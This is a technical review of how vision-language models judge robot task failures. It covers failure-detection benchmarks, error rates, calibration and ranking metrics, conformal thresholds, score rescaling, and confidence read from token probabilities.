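# Confidence and error guarantees for vision-language models that judge robot failures

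## How vision-language models judge robot failures, and how often they err

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Robotics researchers show a VLM a recording of a robot attempting a task, such as putting a cup on a shelf, and ask whether the attempt succeeded. This failure judgment saves people from having to watch every recording, and a single robot-learning experiment can produce thousands of them.

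Because the models make mistakes, engineers also want a number that expresses how likely a failure is, and a rule that turns this number into an alarm while keeping the share of missed failures below an agreed limit. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the alarm level from the ranks of scores on past labelled cases, can supply such a rule. How useful the number and the rule are in practice depends a good deal on how good the models' judgments are.

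### What goes in and what comes out

The barest formal statement of the task comes from Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, who trained a VLM to check a robot that splits a job into subtasks. For a finished subtask the model receives the overall goal *T*, the subtask description *P*ᵢ, and images from before and after the motion. It returns one bit:

VLM(*I*_start, *I*_end, *T*, *P*ᵢ) → *B*, where *B* is 0 or 1.

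The same model can check a plan before the robot moves. For this check, it receives the first image, the goal and the list of subtasks, and outputs one bit indicating whether the plan is correct.

Other systems give the model more evidence or require a fuller answer. The judge released in *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) takes the instruction, ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other camera. It scores the words "true" and "false" at a single output position and converts the scores into a probability of success, without writing an explanation. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, showed models up to twelve frames from part of an episode, asked whether the scene was moving toward or away from the goal, and required a label with a one-sentence reason.

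Whether a robot has failed depends on its instruction. *I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) separates control errors, such as a gripper closing on nothing, from cases where the robot competently does the wrong thing. In one example, the robot is told to rotate a pink cube to the left. It rotates the correct cube, but to the right, and nothing looks wrong in the images alone.

Even a person cannot always tell from a recording whether the robot failed. Chen had one person label 200 clips from public robot datasets, and that person marked 65 of them unclear.

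### Judging a finished attempt, and warning before a failure

A warning, unlike a grade on a completed recording, has to arrive while the robot can still act on it. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) gave models the last 2 to 32 camera frames from robots navigating among people and obstacles, and asked for one of three labels: safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. An answer of "potentially unsafe" counts as the warning. The minimum useful lead time is the robot's reaction time, plus its braking time (speed divided by deceleration), plus a safety margin. A warning is too late if its lead time is below this minimum, too early if it exceeds the minimum by more than an allowance of one to five seconds, and actionable if it falls in between. If no warning precedes the event, the model has missed it.

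In tests of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision), no model recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames in any of 96 configurations. Qwen2.5-VL still reached 73% accuracy, because only 4% of the frames were unsafe. It did better on potentially unsafe frames, the class that triggers the warning. With 32 frames of history, it caught 31% of them from the camera alone and 50% when the prompt also included motion and laser-range data.

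Any judge that uses only the current image can miss a failure that the robot is about to cause. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReAP* that a scene may look normal when the robot proposes an action that will ruin it. Their monitor, which uses an image encoder and no VLM, predicts how the proposed action will change the scene and scores that prediction.

### Misses, false alarms and thresholds

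A judge can miss a failure or raise a false alarm on a success. The counts below are for RoboFAC-7B, a VLM trained specifically to analyse robot failures. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) ran it on 60 recordings.

| | Model answers "failure" | Model answers "success" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 true failures | 30 | 0 (misses) |
| 30 true successes | 28 (false alarms) | 2 |

The model caught all 30 failures, for a miss rate of 0%, but it also flagged 28 of the 30 successes as failures, for a false-alarm rate of 93%. This makes it barely better than always answering "failure", as its balanced accuracy shows. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes cleared: ½(30/30 + 2/30) = 0.53, compared with 0.50 for a constant answer. Plain accuracy can hide this problem when most of the test cases are failures. The model's published test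 split has 960 failures and 244 successes, so the same two rates would give 81% accuracy, close to the 80.6% its developers reported. Always answering "failure" would give 79.7%.

A bare yes or no leaves the user no way to trade one error against the other. A failure score does: it is any number attached to the judgment that is higher when failure is more likely. The user picks a threshold, and the detector raises an alarm for every score at or above it. Chen's judge returns a probability of success *p*, so 1 − *p* can serve as a failure score, and Chen's accuracy figures put the cut at 0.5. Lowering the threshold can only reduce misses and can only add false alarms. (Whether the score ranks failures above successes, and whether it means what it appears to mean as a probability, are separate matters.)

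Where to put the threshold depends on what the verdict is for.

A failure verdict used as a runtime alarm changes what the robot does next. In the system of Pacaud and colleagues, the robot then replans or repeats the motion. If the model misses a failure, the robot continues as if the failed step had succeeded. A false alarm causes an unnecessary retry and may disturb work that was fine. Which error is worse depends on the intervention. *RESCUE* (2026) treats predicting a failure and deciding to intervene as separate problems, and tests monitors on two vision-language-action policies, controllers that map images and an instruction directly to actions. Some monitors that scored well on the usual detection and timing metrics did net harm once their alarms triggered the intervention.

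When a vision-language model's judgments are used as the reward in training, a missed failure rewards the robot for failing, and the learning algorithm will steer it towards more failures of that kind. A false alarm withholds reward from good behaviour, which slows learning but gives the robot nothing to exploit.

When a vision-language model filters training data, a missed failure stays in the training set as an example to imitate. A false alarm discards a good recording, and the loss is roughly the effort of collecting another.

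Both kinds of error distort a policy's measured success rate. If a policy's true success rate is *s*, and the judge has miss rate *m* and false-alarm rate *f*, the measured rate is *s*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *s*)*m*. For example, with invented values of *m* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.1, a policy that succeeds 40% of the time scores 54%, and one that succeeds 60% of the time scores 66%. Both scores are too high, and the 20-point gap between the policies shrinks to 12 points.

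A VLM's verdicts can also serve as training labels for a safety filter, a program that checks each action a robot proposes and overrides the dangerous ones. A latent safety filter does this using a learned, compressed representation of the camera images. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), a learned classifier marks which compressed states count as failures, and the filter uses these to work out what to avoid. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) considers taking the labels from a VLM that sees an image and a written rule, such as one against disturbing a named object. The study queried eleven VLMs on images that combined a view of the scene with one from the robot's wrist. Errors in the labels carry over into the filter, so each failure the VLM misses trains the filter to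 treat a dangerous state as safe. However, a filter calibrated to accept failures only rarely also refuses safe actions, according to *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026).

### FailBench: thirteen detectors on fourteen sources

Most earlier tests of robot-failure detectors used data from a single collection effort, labelled in one way. Many also used artificial failures, made by editing a successful trajectory or pairing a recording with the wrong instruction. A detector can score well on such a test by recognising signs that the failures are artificial. In September 2026, Navasardyan and colleagues published a benchmark meant to avoid both problems. They screened about 30 public datasets and kept fourteen, twelve from real robots and two from simulation. The benchmark contains 2,197 attempts, of which 1,176 are failures. Three quarters of the failures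 occurred naturally, during policy runs or human teleoperation. They kept the original collectors' outcome labels, but inspected about a quarter of the samples by hand and replaced any sample whose label looked wrong or ambiguous.

Each detector received the instruction and a video of the attempt, and judged whether the attempt succeeded. Models that could not take video received 32 still frames instead, and two sources provide only start and end images. The main score is the mean balanced accuracy over the thirteen sources that contain both successes and failures. The fourteenth, REFLECT, has 30 failures and no successes, so its score is only the share of failures caught. The table also shows the sources with the highest and lowest average scores, RoboFAC and REASSEMBLE. REASSEMBLE contains recordings of people assembling small parts on a task board by remote control.

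| Detector | Type | Mean balanced accuracy | RoboFAC | REASSEMBLE | REFLECT failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | general | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | general | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | general | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | general | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | general | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
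| Guardian | failure detector | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| RoboReward-8B | failure detector | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | robotics | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| ViFailback-8B | failure detector | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | robotics | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking | general | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| RoboFAC-7B | failure detector | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
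| FailSense-Calvin-3B | failure detector | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

The best detector is wrong about one time in four on average, but results vary widely by source. Gemini 3 Flash scores 0.90 on one source and 0.60 on another, and most of the detectors tested are at chance on assembly. Navasardyan and colleagues explain this variation by the kind of evidence a verdict needs. Detectors do well when they can judge the outcome by which object moved where, but they mostly fail when they have to tell whether a peg is seated or the jaws really hold something, which shows in only a few dozen pixels. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on an informal reading of errors, without a fixed protocol, and the benchmark does not label its samples by type of evidence.

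Surprisingly, the five detectors trained specifically to find robot failures score below every general model except the smallest. Each also scores below the model it was trained from, given the same prompt and inputs. RoboReward-8B scores 0.619 and ViFailback-8B scores 0.587, against 0.675 for the base of each. Guardian nearly matches its base, 0.627 to 0.629, but only because of two data sources that its own developers built. On the other eleven, it scores 0.596 and its base scores 0.639. Pacaud and colleagues had found Guardian level with or ahead of GPT-4o at detecting execution failures on three real-world test sets, but GPT-4o leads by six points on FailBench's wider range of data. The training seems to have taught these models more about their own datasets than about recognising failure in general.

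### How the errors lean, and what reduces them

Gemma-4-31B-it exposes its reasoning, so Navasardyan and colleagues read its traces on clips it got wrong. They did this for no other model. Often a trace mentions the doubtful detail but still concludes that the robot succeeded. One trace, about a failed stack, ends with "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." In another clip, the gripper drops an apple on the way to a bowl and the bowl stays empty in every later frame, but the trace describes the apple as clearly visible inside it. The model treats success as the default and requires proof of failure. For most of the uses above, missing a failure is worse than raising a false alarm. RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B have the opposite bias and answer "failure" almost regardless of the input.

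The same model wrote more on the clips it got wrong, averaging 1,868 characters against 1,464 on the ones it got right. The paper concludes that extra reasoning does not remove the bias. The figures support only the narrower claim that the errors did not come from the model writing less on hard clips. Hard clips may lead to longer reasoning, so testing the paper's conclusion would require running the same clips at different reasoning budgets.

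Different models tend to misjudge different clips. The overlap between two detectors' errors is the number of clips both get wrong divided by the number at least one gets wrong. It averages 0.28 over all 78 pairs. The highest value, 0.82, is for the two detectors that nearly always answer "failure", and reflects that shared tendency more than any similarity in how they interpret the clips. Although low overlap should make voting more useful, a majority vote of the three strongest detectors scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best one alone, at about three times the cost. On assembly, the vote scored only 0.55.

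Cropping did about as well with fewer resources. A VLM first looks at four frames and the task sentence, without knowing the outcome, and draws a box around the region that should show whether the robot succeeded. The detector then judges the cropped recording. With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0015). Accuracy rose by almost 11 points on one simulated source but fell by more than 3 on two real ones. On assembly, it rose from 0.567 to 0.591.

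These later runs also show that some of the single-source numbers are only approximate. Without cropping, Gemini 3 Flash caught 17 of the 30 REFLECT failures in these runs but 12 in the main comparison, which used different settings. No model scored above 0.60 on assembly in the main comparison, but in the cropping experiments Gemma-4-31B-it reached 0.61 on full frames and 0.65 when everything outside the box was blacked out.

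### Results on newer models

As of December 2026, there are general models stronger than any of these thirteen, and the FailBench scores can't be used to predict how the stronger models would perform. A few studies from autumn 2026 test newer models on other data.

Chen gave GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 four frames from each attempt. Their balanced accuracy was 91.9% to 93.3% on 268 attempts by low-cost SO-101 arms, but 73.9% to 79.1% on 459 attempts from other laboratories and robots. Chen's own specialised judge received more frames. Like the older specialists, it beat its base model on the SO-101 data (95.2% versus 88.1%) but not on data from the unfamiliar laboratories (78.2% versus 79.4%).

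These figures cannot be compared directly with FailBench's, although both studies draw on the same two collections. On the SO-101 collection, the newer models look far better than the older panel, whose best score was 0.78. On the collection from other laboratories, GPT-6 Astra's 77.8% is lower than the older Gemini 3 Flash's 0.83. The two studies selected different clips and showed the models different amounts of video, which could account for either gap.

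Zhao and Yang tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.7 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol on 240 clips of robots either progressing or regressing. All three recognised progress more reliably than regress: 95% versus 89% for Gemini, 87% versus 78% for Qwen, and 95% versus 85% for GPT. Text also swayed them easily. This was tested on clips of regress that a model had judged correctly when played both forward and in reverse. Adding one log line that claimed progress flipped 32 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 91 correct verdicts, while a neutral line flipped none. Warning the model that the log might be wrong reduced the number of flipped verdicts from 32 to 1. The models ran at low image detail and with little or no reasoning, so the results might differ with higher detail or more reasoning.

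Naming the cause of a failure is harder than detecting it. *F4R* (2026) tested several current VLMs on this task using the public ViFailback benchmark, and the best, GPT-5.6-Terra, named the correct cause 65.42% of the time.

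## Calibrated confidence, ranking quality and miss rate

Most of the results so far concern yes-or-no verdicts. For a failure score, we also need to know whether a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance of failure (calibration), whether failures score higher than successes (ranking quality), and what share of failures falls below the threshold (miss rate). Papers often report only one of these, but a good result on one doesn't guarantee good results on the others.

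### Calibration

Let *Y* be 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and let *S* be the failure score. The score is calibrated if, for every value *s* that it takes,

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*) = *s*.

If failure scores are calibrated, one in five attempts that score 0.2 fails. No single attempt can confirm or refute this. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) point out in *Classifier Calibration* that testing it takes a large and varied set of forecasts.

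The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort *N* labelled attempts into bins by score, compare each bin's average score with the share of its attempts that failed, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of attempts *n*ₘ in it:

ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × | failure shareₘ − average scoreₘ |

The probabilities from Chen's specialised judge were off by about 3 percentage points on average on the familiar SO-101 arms (expected calibration error, ECE, of 0.032) and by about 15 points on attempts from unfamiliar laboratories (ECE of 0.148).

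ECE depends on the choice of bins. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used 15 bins of equal width, and Chen used ten. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used 12 bins with equal numbers of attempts, so the three papers' ECE values are hard to compare. Small samples also add noise to ECE. Zollo and Zemel had 500 simulated attempts per group of tasks, or about 42 per bin. With so few, even a perfectly calibrated score would typically have an ECE of a few hundredths.

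The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between score and outcome:

Brier = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

The Brier score splits into calibration loss and refinement loss. Calibration loss is the squared gap between the model's score and the true failure share at that score. Refinement loss comes from failures and successes that share the same score. Some papers sum the Brier score over both classes, which doubles its value.

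### Ranking quality

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the order of the scores. Pair every failure with every success and count the pairs in which the failure scores higher, with ties counting half:

AUROC = (pairs won + ½ × pairs tied) / (number of failures × number of successes)

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains the same quantity as a bet on one random pair. A value of 0.5 means the bet does no better than a coin flip, and 1 means it always wins.

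Two invented scores show how far ranking and calibration can come apart. Each covers 100 attempts, of which 40 failed.

| Score | AUROC | ECE, ten equal bins | ECE, one bin per score value | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 for every attempt | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.49 for each failure, 0.41 for each success | 1.00 | 0.042 | 0.45 | 0.205 |

The constant score gives every attempt the base rate, the overall share of failures. It is perfectly calibrated, but *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) notes that such forecasts are useless for guiding decisions. The other score separates failures from successes perfectly, but its values are far from the actual failure rates, which are 100% for attempts scored 0.49 and 0% for those scored 0.41.

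Ten-bin ECE barely detects this miscalibration, because both values fall in the bin from 0.4 to 0.5, where the average score of 0.442 is close to the failure share of 0.40. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves that grouping scores in this way underestimates the calibration error. The Brier score does reflect the problem, since all of its 0.205 is calibration loss. The constant score has a Brier score of 0.24, all of which is refinement loss.

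Zollo and Zemel found a similar pattern in real scores when they compared a robot policy's confidence at the current step with its average confidence over all steps so far. The average separated failed attempts from successful ones better, but its ECE was generally worse. The average confidence stayed high even for a group of attempts that nearly all failed.

These numbers can also mislead because much of the language-model literature measures a model's confidence that its own answer is right, rather than its confidence that the robot failed. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026), for example, defines AUROC over correct and incorrect answers, but evaluating a robot monitor requires AUROC over failures and successes. The difference also matters for calibration. Suppose a judge answers "failure" 100 times and "success" 100 times,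 always with 80% confidence, and is right on 70 of the "failure" answers and 90 of the "success" answers. It is right 80% of the time overall, so its confidence in its answers is calibrated. But if we convert that confidence to a probability of failure, the "failure" answers get 0.8 when 70% of them are failures, and the "success" answers get 0.2 when 10% are.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also checked the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of the reports included calibration, so robot engineers will usually have to measure it themselves.

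### How a calibrated score can miss a third of failures

Suppose a perfectly calibrated failure score takes only two values across 1,000 attempts. It is 0.05 for 900 attempts, 45 of which fail, and 0.8 for the other 100, 80 of which fail. An alarm that goes off at scores of 0.1 or above catches the 80 failures and misses the 45, so the miss rate is 45/125 = 36%.

It is tempting to think that a threshold of 0.1 caps misses at 10%. What it caps is the share of failures among the attempts that raise no alarm, which here is 5%. Calibration conditions on the score: given this score, how often does the attempt fail? The miss rate conditions on failure: given that the attempt failed, how often was its score below the threshold *t*? Bayes' rule connects the two:

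P(*S* < *t* | *Y* = 1) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* < *t*) × P(*S* < *t*) / P(*Y* = 1) = 0.05 × 0.9 / 0.125 = 0.36

Each low-scoring attempt is fairly safe, but there are so many of them that together they contain over a third of the failures.

Good ranking doesn't determine the miss rate either. The score that gives 0.49 to failures and 0.41 to successes ranks perfectly, but it misses every failure at the customary threshold of 0.5. Chen's results include a less extreme example from real models. On attempts from unfamiliar laboratories, the robot reward model Robometer-4B and the decision model Liquid D1 had nearly the same AUROC (0.818 and 0.828), but their balanced accuracies at a threshold of 0.5 were 59.8% and 74.7%, probably because 0.5 is a poor threshold for Robometer's scores.

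Bounding the miss rate requires a threshold chosen for that purpose, and conformal prediction chooses it from the scores of known failures. Its users also call this step calibration, but they mean something different. A calibrated score is a true probability. Calibrating a conformal threshold means setting it so that an error rate stays below a limit, which works even if the scores are not probabilities. The "calibration set" is the held-out labelled data used to choose the threshold.

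### Rescaling a score

When a score ranks attempts well but its values are inaccurate, the values can often be corrected using labelled attempts, without changing the model. The model must not have been trained on these attempts, and it is safest to keep them separate from the calibration set too.

Two common methods adjust the log-odds of the score, *z* = ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)), and convert the result back into a probability with σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

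**Temperature scaling** divides the log-odds by one positive number *T*:

*s*′ = σ(*z* / *T*)

Fitting *T* means computing *z* for every held-out attempt, trying values of *T*, and keeping the one with the lowest log loss. Log loss is the average, over attempts, of −ln of the probability that the score gave to the actual outcome. A *T* above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence: with *T* = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and 0.05 becomes 0.19. A *T* below 1, such as the 0.9 that Chen's judge uses, pushes scores towards 0 or 1. In Guo and colleagues' 2017 tests, fitting *T* cut one image classifier's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

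Temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5, so verdicts at that threshold stay the same. It therefore can't correct a score that is biased toward one verdict. With the 0.49/0.41 score, the failures stay below 0.5 for every value of *T*.

**Platt scaling** adds a shift:

*s*′ = σ(*a* × *z* + *b*)

Logistic regression on the held-out attempts finds the *a* and *b* with the lowest log loss. The shift *b* can correct an overall bias towards failure or success by moving all scores the other way. If the score separates the held-out failures and successes perfectly, the log loss keeps falling as *a* grows, which pushes the fitted scores towards exactly 0 and 1. To prevent this, John Platt softened the labels, as *Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) describes. Failures get (*n*_F + 1)/(*n*_F + 2) instead of 1, and successes get 1/(*n*_S + 2) instead of 0, where *n*_F and *n*_S are the numbers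 of failures and successes. With 40 failures and 60 successes, the labels become 0.976 and 0.016.

Platt scaling can also take a score that is not a probability, with the raw score replacing *z*. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *VLAConf*, trained a score on successful demonstrations only. The score rises as the robot's situation becomes less like those demonstrations, and it has no natural scale. A small set of labelled successes and failures was then enough to fit a Platt curve from this score to a probability of success. If the score is already a probability, the log-odds step is important. Silva Filho and colleagues show that without it, Platt scaling corrects overconfidence poorly and can distort a score that was already calibrated.

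**Isotonic regression** assumes only that the chance of failure never falls as the score rises. It sorts the held-out attempts from lowest to highest score and assigns 1 to each failure and 0 to each success. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, it merges the two and gives both the average of their outcomes. It keeps merging neighbouring groups this way until the values never decrease. For example, the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 become 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1, 1. A new attempt gets the value of the group where its score falls. The method can fit almost any rising curve, but the values of its end groups are often exactly 0 or 1, and a handful of attempts is too little evidence for that certainty. Users commonly clip these values.

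Temperature scaling is strictly increasing, and so is Platt scaling when *a* is positive. Both keep the attempts in the same order, which leaves AUROC unchanged. Each threshold on the old scale has a counterpart on the new one that raises the same alarms. These methods can therefore make 0.5 a better threshold, but they can't catch more failures at the same false-alarm rate. Isotonic regression is not strictly increasing. It creates ties, and no threshold can separate the three attempts at ⅓.

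### When failures become rarer

A calibrated score can stop being calibrated because the robot got better. Suppose the policy in the 1,000-attempt example improves until only 1% of attempts fail, down from 12.5%, while failures and successes each look the same as before. Statisticians call this label shift. Bayes' rule in odds form is

P(failure | *s*) / P(success | *s*) = [P(*s* | failure) / P(*s* | success)] × [π / (1 − π)],

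where π is the base rate. Only the last factor has changed, so with π′ as the new base rate,

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

Flores and colleagues use the same correction for medical predictions. Here it multiplies the odds of failure by (1/99)/(1/7), or about 0.071. A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, which shrink to 0.28 to 1, a probability of 22%. A score of 0.05 shrinks to 0.4%. Counting attempts also gives 22% for a score of 0.8. Of 10,000 attempts, 100 now fail, and 64 of those score 0.8. About 226 successes get the same score, so failures make up 64 of the 290 attempts that score 0.8.

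The miss rate is still 36% and AUROC is still 0.81, because both are conditional on the true outcomes. But the share of alarms that are real has fallen from four in five to about one in five. Averaging the uncorrected scores would put the policy's failure rate at 7.2%, when the true rate is 1%.

The correction needs an estimate of the new base rate and a score that is already calibrated. Modern neural networks often don't produce calibrated scores, as Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) note in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*.

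For robots, the doubtful assumption is that failures still look the same. A better policy may stop dropping objects but still seat pegs badly, and Navasardyan and colleagues found that detectors performed close to chance on assembly. The miss rate would then rise as failures became rarer. Chen's results also suggest that more than the base rate changes between settings. Failures made up 59% of the SO-101 attempts and 43% of those from unfamiliar laboratories, where the judge's failure probabilities were often too high. A lower base rate could make those probabilities too high, but it could not lower AUROC from 0.993 to 0.890.

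### Which property a use needs

Farooq and colleagues found that the best set-up for early warnings depended on whether the priority was accurate assessment, reliable confidence or timely warning. The best choice of failure score also depends on which of these matters most.

Weighing costs takes probabilities. If an attempt fails with probability *p*, staying silent costs *p* × *C*_miss on average and raising an alarm costs (1 − *p*) × *C*_false. The alarm is worth raising when

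*p* ≥ *C*_false / (*C*_false + *C*_miss).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1, as in the 36% example. Missing 36% of failures is then the least harmful choice, because raising alarms on the 900 low-scoring attempts as well would prevent 45 misses, equivalent to 405 false alarms, but add 855 false alarms. Flores and colleagues add that attempts scored above the threshold only need to have a failure risk above the threshold value, and those scored below it a lower risk, so the score need not be calibrated everywhere.

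Sorting requires only a good ranking. A reviewer with time for 50 clips out of 1,000 wants to see the most likely failures first, and a filter that discards the worst tenth of a dataset uses only the order of the scores. Even for sorting, AUROC is a rough guide, because it weights every pair of a failure and a success equally, while the reviewer sees only the top of the list.

When a missed failure could injure someone and nobody is willing to put a price on it, the alarm usually has an agreed limit on missed failures, so its miss rate must be bounded. Better ranking helps such an alarm by reducing the number of false alarms at a given miss rate. Strictly increasing rescaling of the confidence scores doesn't help, because it leaves the available trade-offs between missed failures and false alarms unchanged.

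## Confidence read from token probabilities and hidden states

Before a VLM writes its verdict, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. The probabilities of the competing verdicts are one source of a graded failure score.

### From answer tokens to a failure score

Suppose the prompt asks whether the robot completed the task, and the model gives the next token these invented probabilities:

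| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.40 |
| "yes" | 0.20 |
| "No" | 0.15 |
| "no" | 0.05 |
| anything else | 0.20 |

The first step is to merge the spellings, which gives 0.60 for yes and 0.20 for no. The second is to divide by their sum, so that the two verdicts add up to 1. The failure score is 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. In general, with *q*(*v*) for the probability of token *v*,

*S* = Σ *q*(failure tokens) / [Σ *q*(failure tokens) + Σ *q*(success tokens)]

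*Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) scores text judges this way. Without the division, an answer with probability 0.60 on the "yes" tokens and 0.20 on the "no" tokens has two different failure scores, 0.20 from the "no" tokens or 0.40 from one minus the "yes" tokens.

Real models can put a lot of probability on tokens other than the expected answers. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) asked VLMs whether a video shows a robot completing its instruction, and measured the probability of the token "True". On 150 successful attempts, the average log-probability was −1.68, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.19. Read as the chance of success, that would mean the attempts had probably failed. The probability was still informative, because it fell to about 0.006 when the videos were paired with instructions from other tasks.

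The score can also be expressed as log-odds, *L* = ln(*p*_failure / *p*_success), which is −1.10 in the example. When each verdict is a single token, *L* is the difference between the raw scores (logits) that the network gives the two tokens, because the normalizing sum over the vocabulary cancels out. Chen's RoboJev judge uses this difference and applies temperature scaling.

For success detection, TOPReward combines two scores based on log-odds. One is the log-odds from a yes/no question about the whole video. The other is how much the log-odds of "True" over "False" rise between the first few seconds of the video and the full attempt. On 279 attempts, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.939 with Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.965 with Qwen3-VL-32B, though neither model was trained on robot success labels. Robometer-4B, a reward model trained for the task, reached 0.930. Chen and colleagues put the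 two scores on a common scale using their mean and spread across the test attempts, but a live alarm would have to fix those values in advance.

The base model of Chen's judge also ranked attempts from unfamiliar laboratories well before any robot training, with an AUROC of 0.900.

When a verdict spans several tokens, one can multiply their probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it, or read only the first token at which the possible verdicts differ. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) instead averages over the whole answer when it compares internal with stated confidence. Averaging suits short answers better than structured ones. For example, if nine formatting tokens each have a probability of 1 and the verdict token has a probability of 0.6, the average is 0.96.

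### Wording, format and option order

The same video can get a different score when only the text around it changes. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, showed models identical robot videos with about nine reworded instructions each and asked for a progress score from 1 to 5. They counted a contradiction when one wording got a 1 or 2 and another got a 4 or 5. When the rewording turned an action into a goal or the reverse, the contradiction rate was 30% of videos for GPT-5.1, 31% for Gemini 3 Flash, 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11% for RoboReward-8B. A low rate doesn't show that a judge is accurate, since one that always answers "success" would never contradict itself. The study used scores that the models wrote out, not token probabilities, but those probabilities depend on the same text.

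Chen and colleagues found that prompt format also affects TOPReward's score. They measured how well the score followed the order of frames in successful attempts. Qwen3-VL-8B's rank correlation was 0.945 with the bare prompt and 0.500 with the same prompt in chat format. Gemini's interface requires chat format, which may be part of why Gemini did poorly with this method.

Some judges don't begin with their verdict. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, studied text judges that pick the better of two responses. Three Qwen3 judges opened with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. Reading the verdict tokens at the first position anyway mostly returned whichever response came first. Swapping the order of the responses flipped 89.7% of these forced readings, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote its answer out. Dividing by the sum of the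 verdict tokens' probabilities hides this problem, because the resulting score looks normal even when that sum is only 1%. The sum is therefore worth logging.

One remedy for order effects is to ask twice, with the options swapped, and average the log-odds. If an option gains a fixed amount *c* from being listed first, the two log-odds are *L* + *c* and *L* − *c*, which average to *L*, the value without the order effect. Real order effects may not be constant, so averaging may not cancel them completely.

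All of this ties a threshold to one exact prompt. Anyone who edits the prompt has to set the threshold again.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Many judges write out their reasoning first. By the time such a judge reaches the verdict, its own text has usually settled the matter, and the verdict token mostly copies the conclusion. Write *x* for the video and prompt, and *r* for a piece of reasoning. The probability we want averages over everything the model might have written:

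P(failure | *x*) = Σ_*r* P(*r* | *x*) × P(failure | *x*, *r*)

The verdict token's probability gives only the last factor, for the one *r* that the model sampled. Suppose 30% of possible reasonings conclude that the robot failed, and the verdict follows the reasoning 99.9% of the time. The failure score should be about 0.30, but a single sampled reasoning gives 0.999 or 0.001.

*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b on checking factual claims, requiring it to give reasons before its verdict. Across 279 responses, the probability of the chosen verdict had a median of 1.000 and never fell below 0.99998. In 57 of those responses, the model took a side although the correct label was "conflicting", and "conflicting" was never among the twenty most likely tokens.

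One fix is to ask for the verdict before the explanation, which can preserve more of the spread in the judge's grade distribution. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports that when GPT-4o graded single responses, the standard deviation of this distribution was 0.103 without prior reasoning and 0.039 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, dropping the reasoning raised accuracy from 72.7% to 79.3% when the probability-weighted average grade decided the result, but only from 69.6% to 72.2% when the most likely grade did. Dropping it can also lower accuracy, as it did for Prometheus-2-7B, which fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on one benchmark when choosing directly between two responses. These are older models that judge text, so a robotics team would have to test both orders on its own videos.

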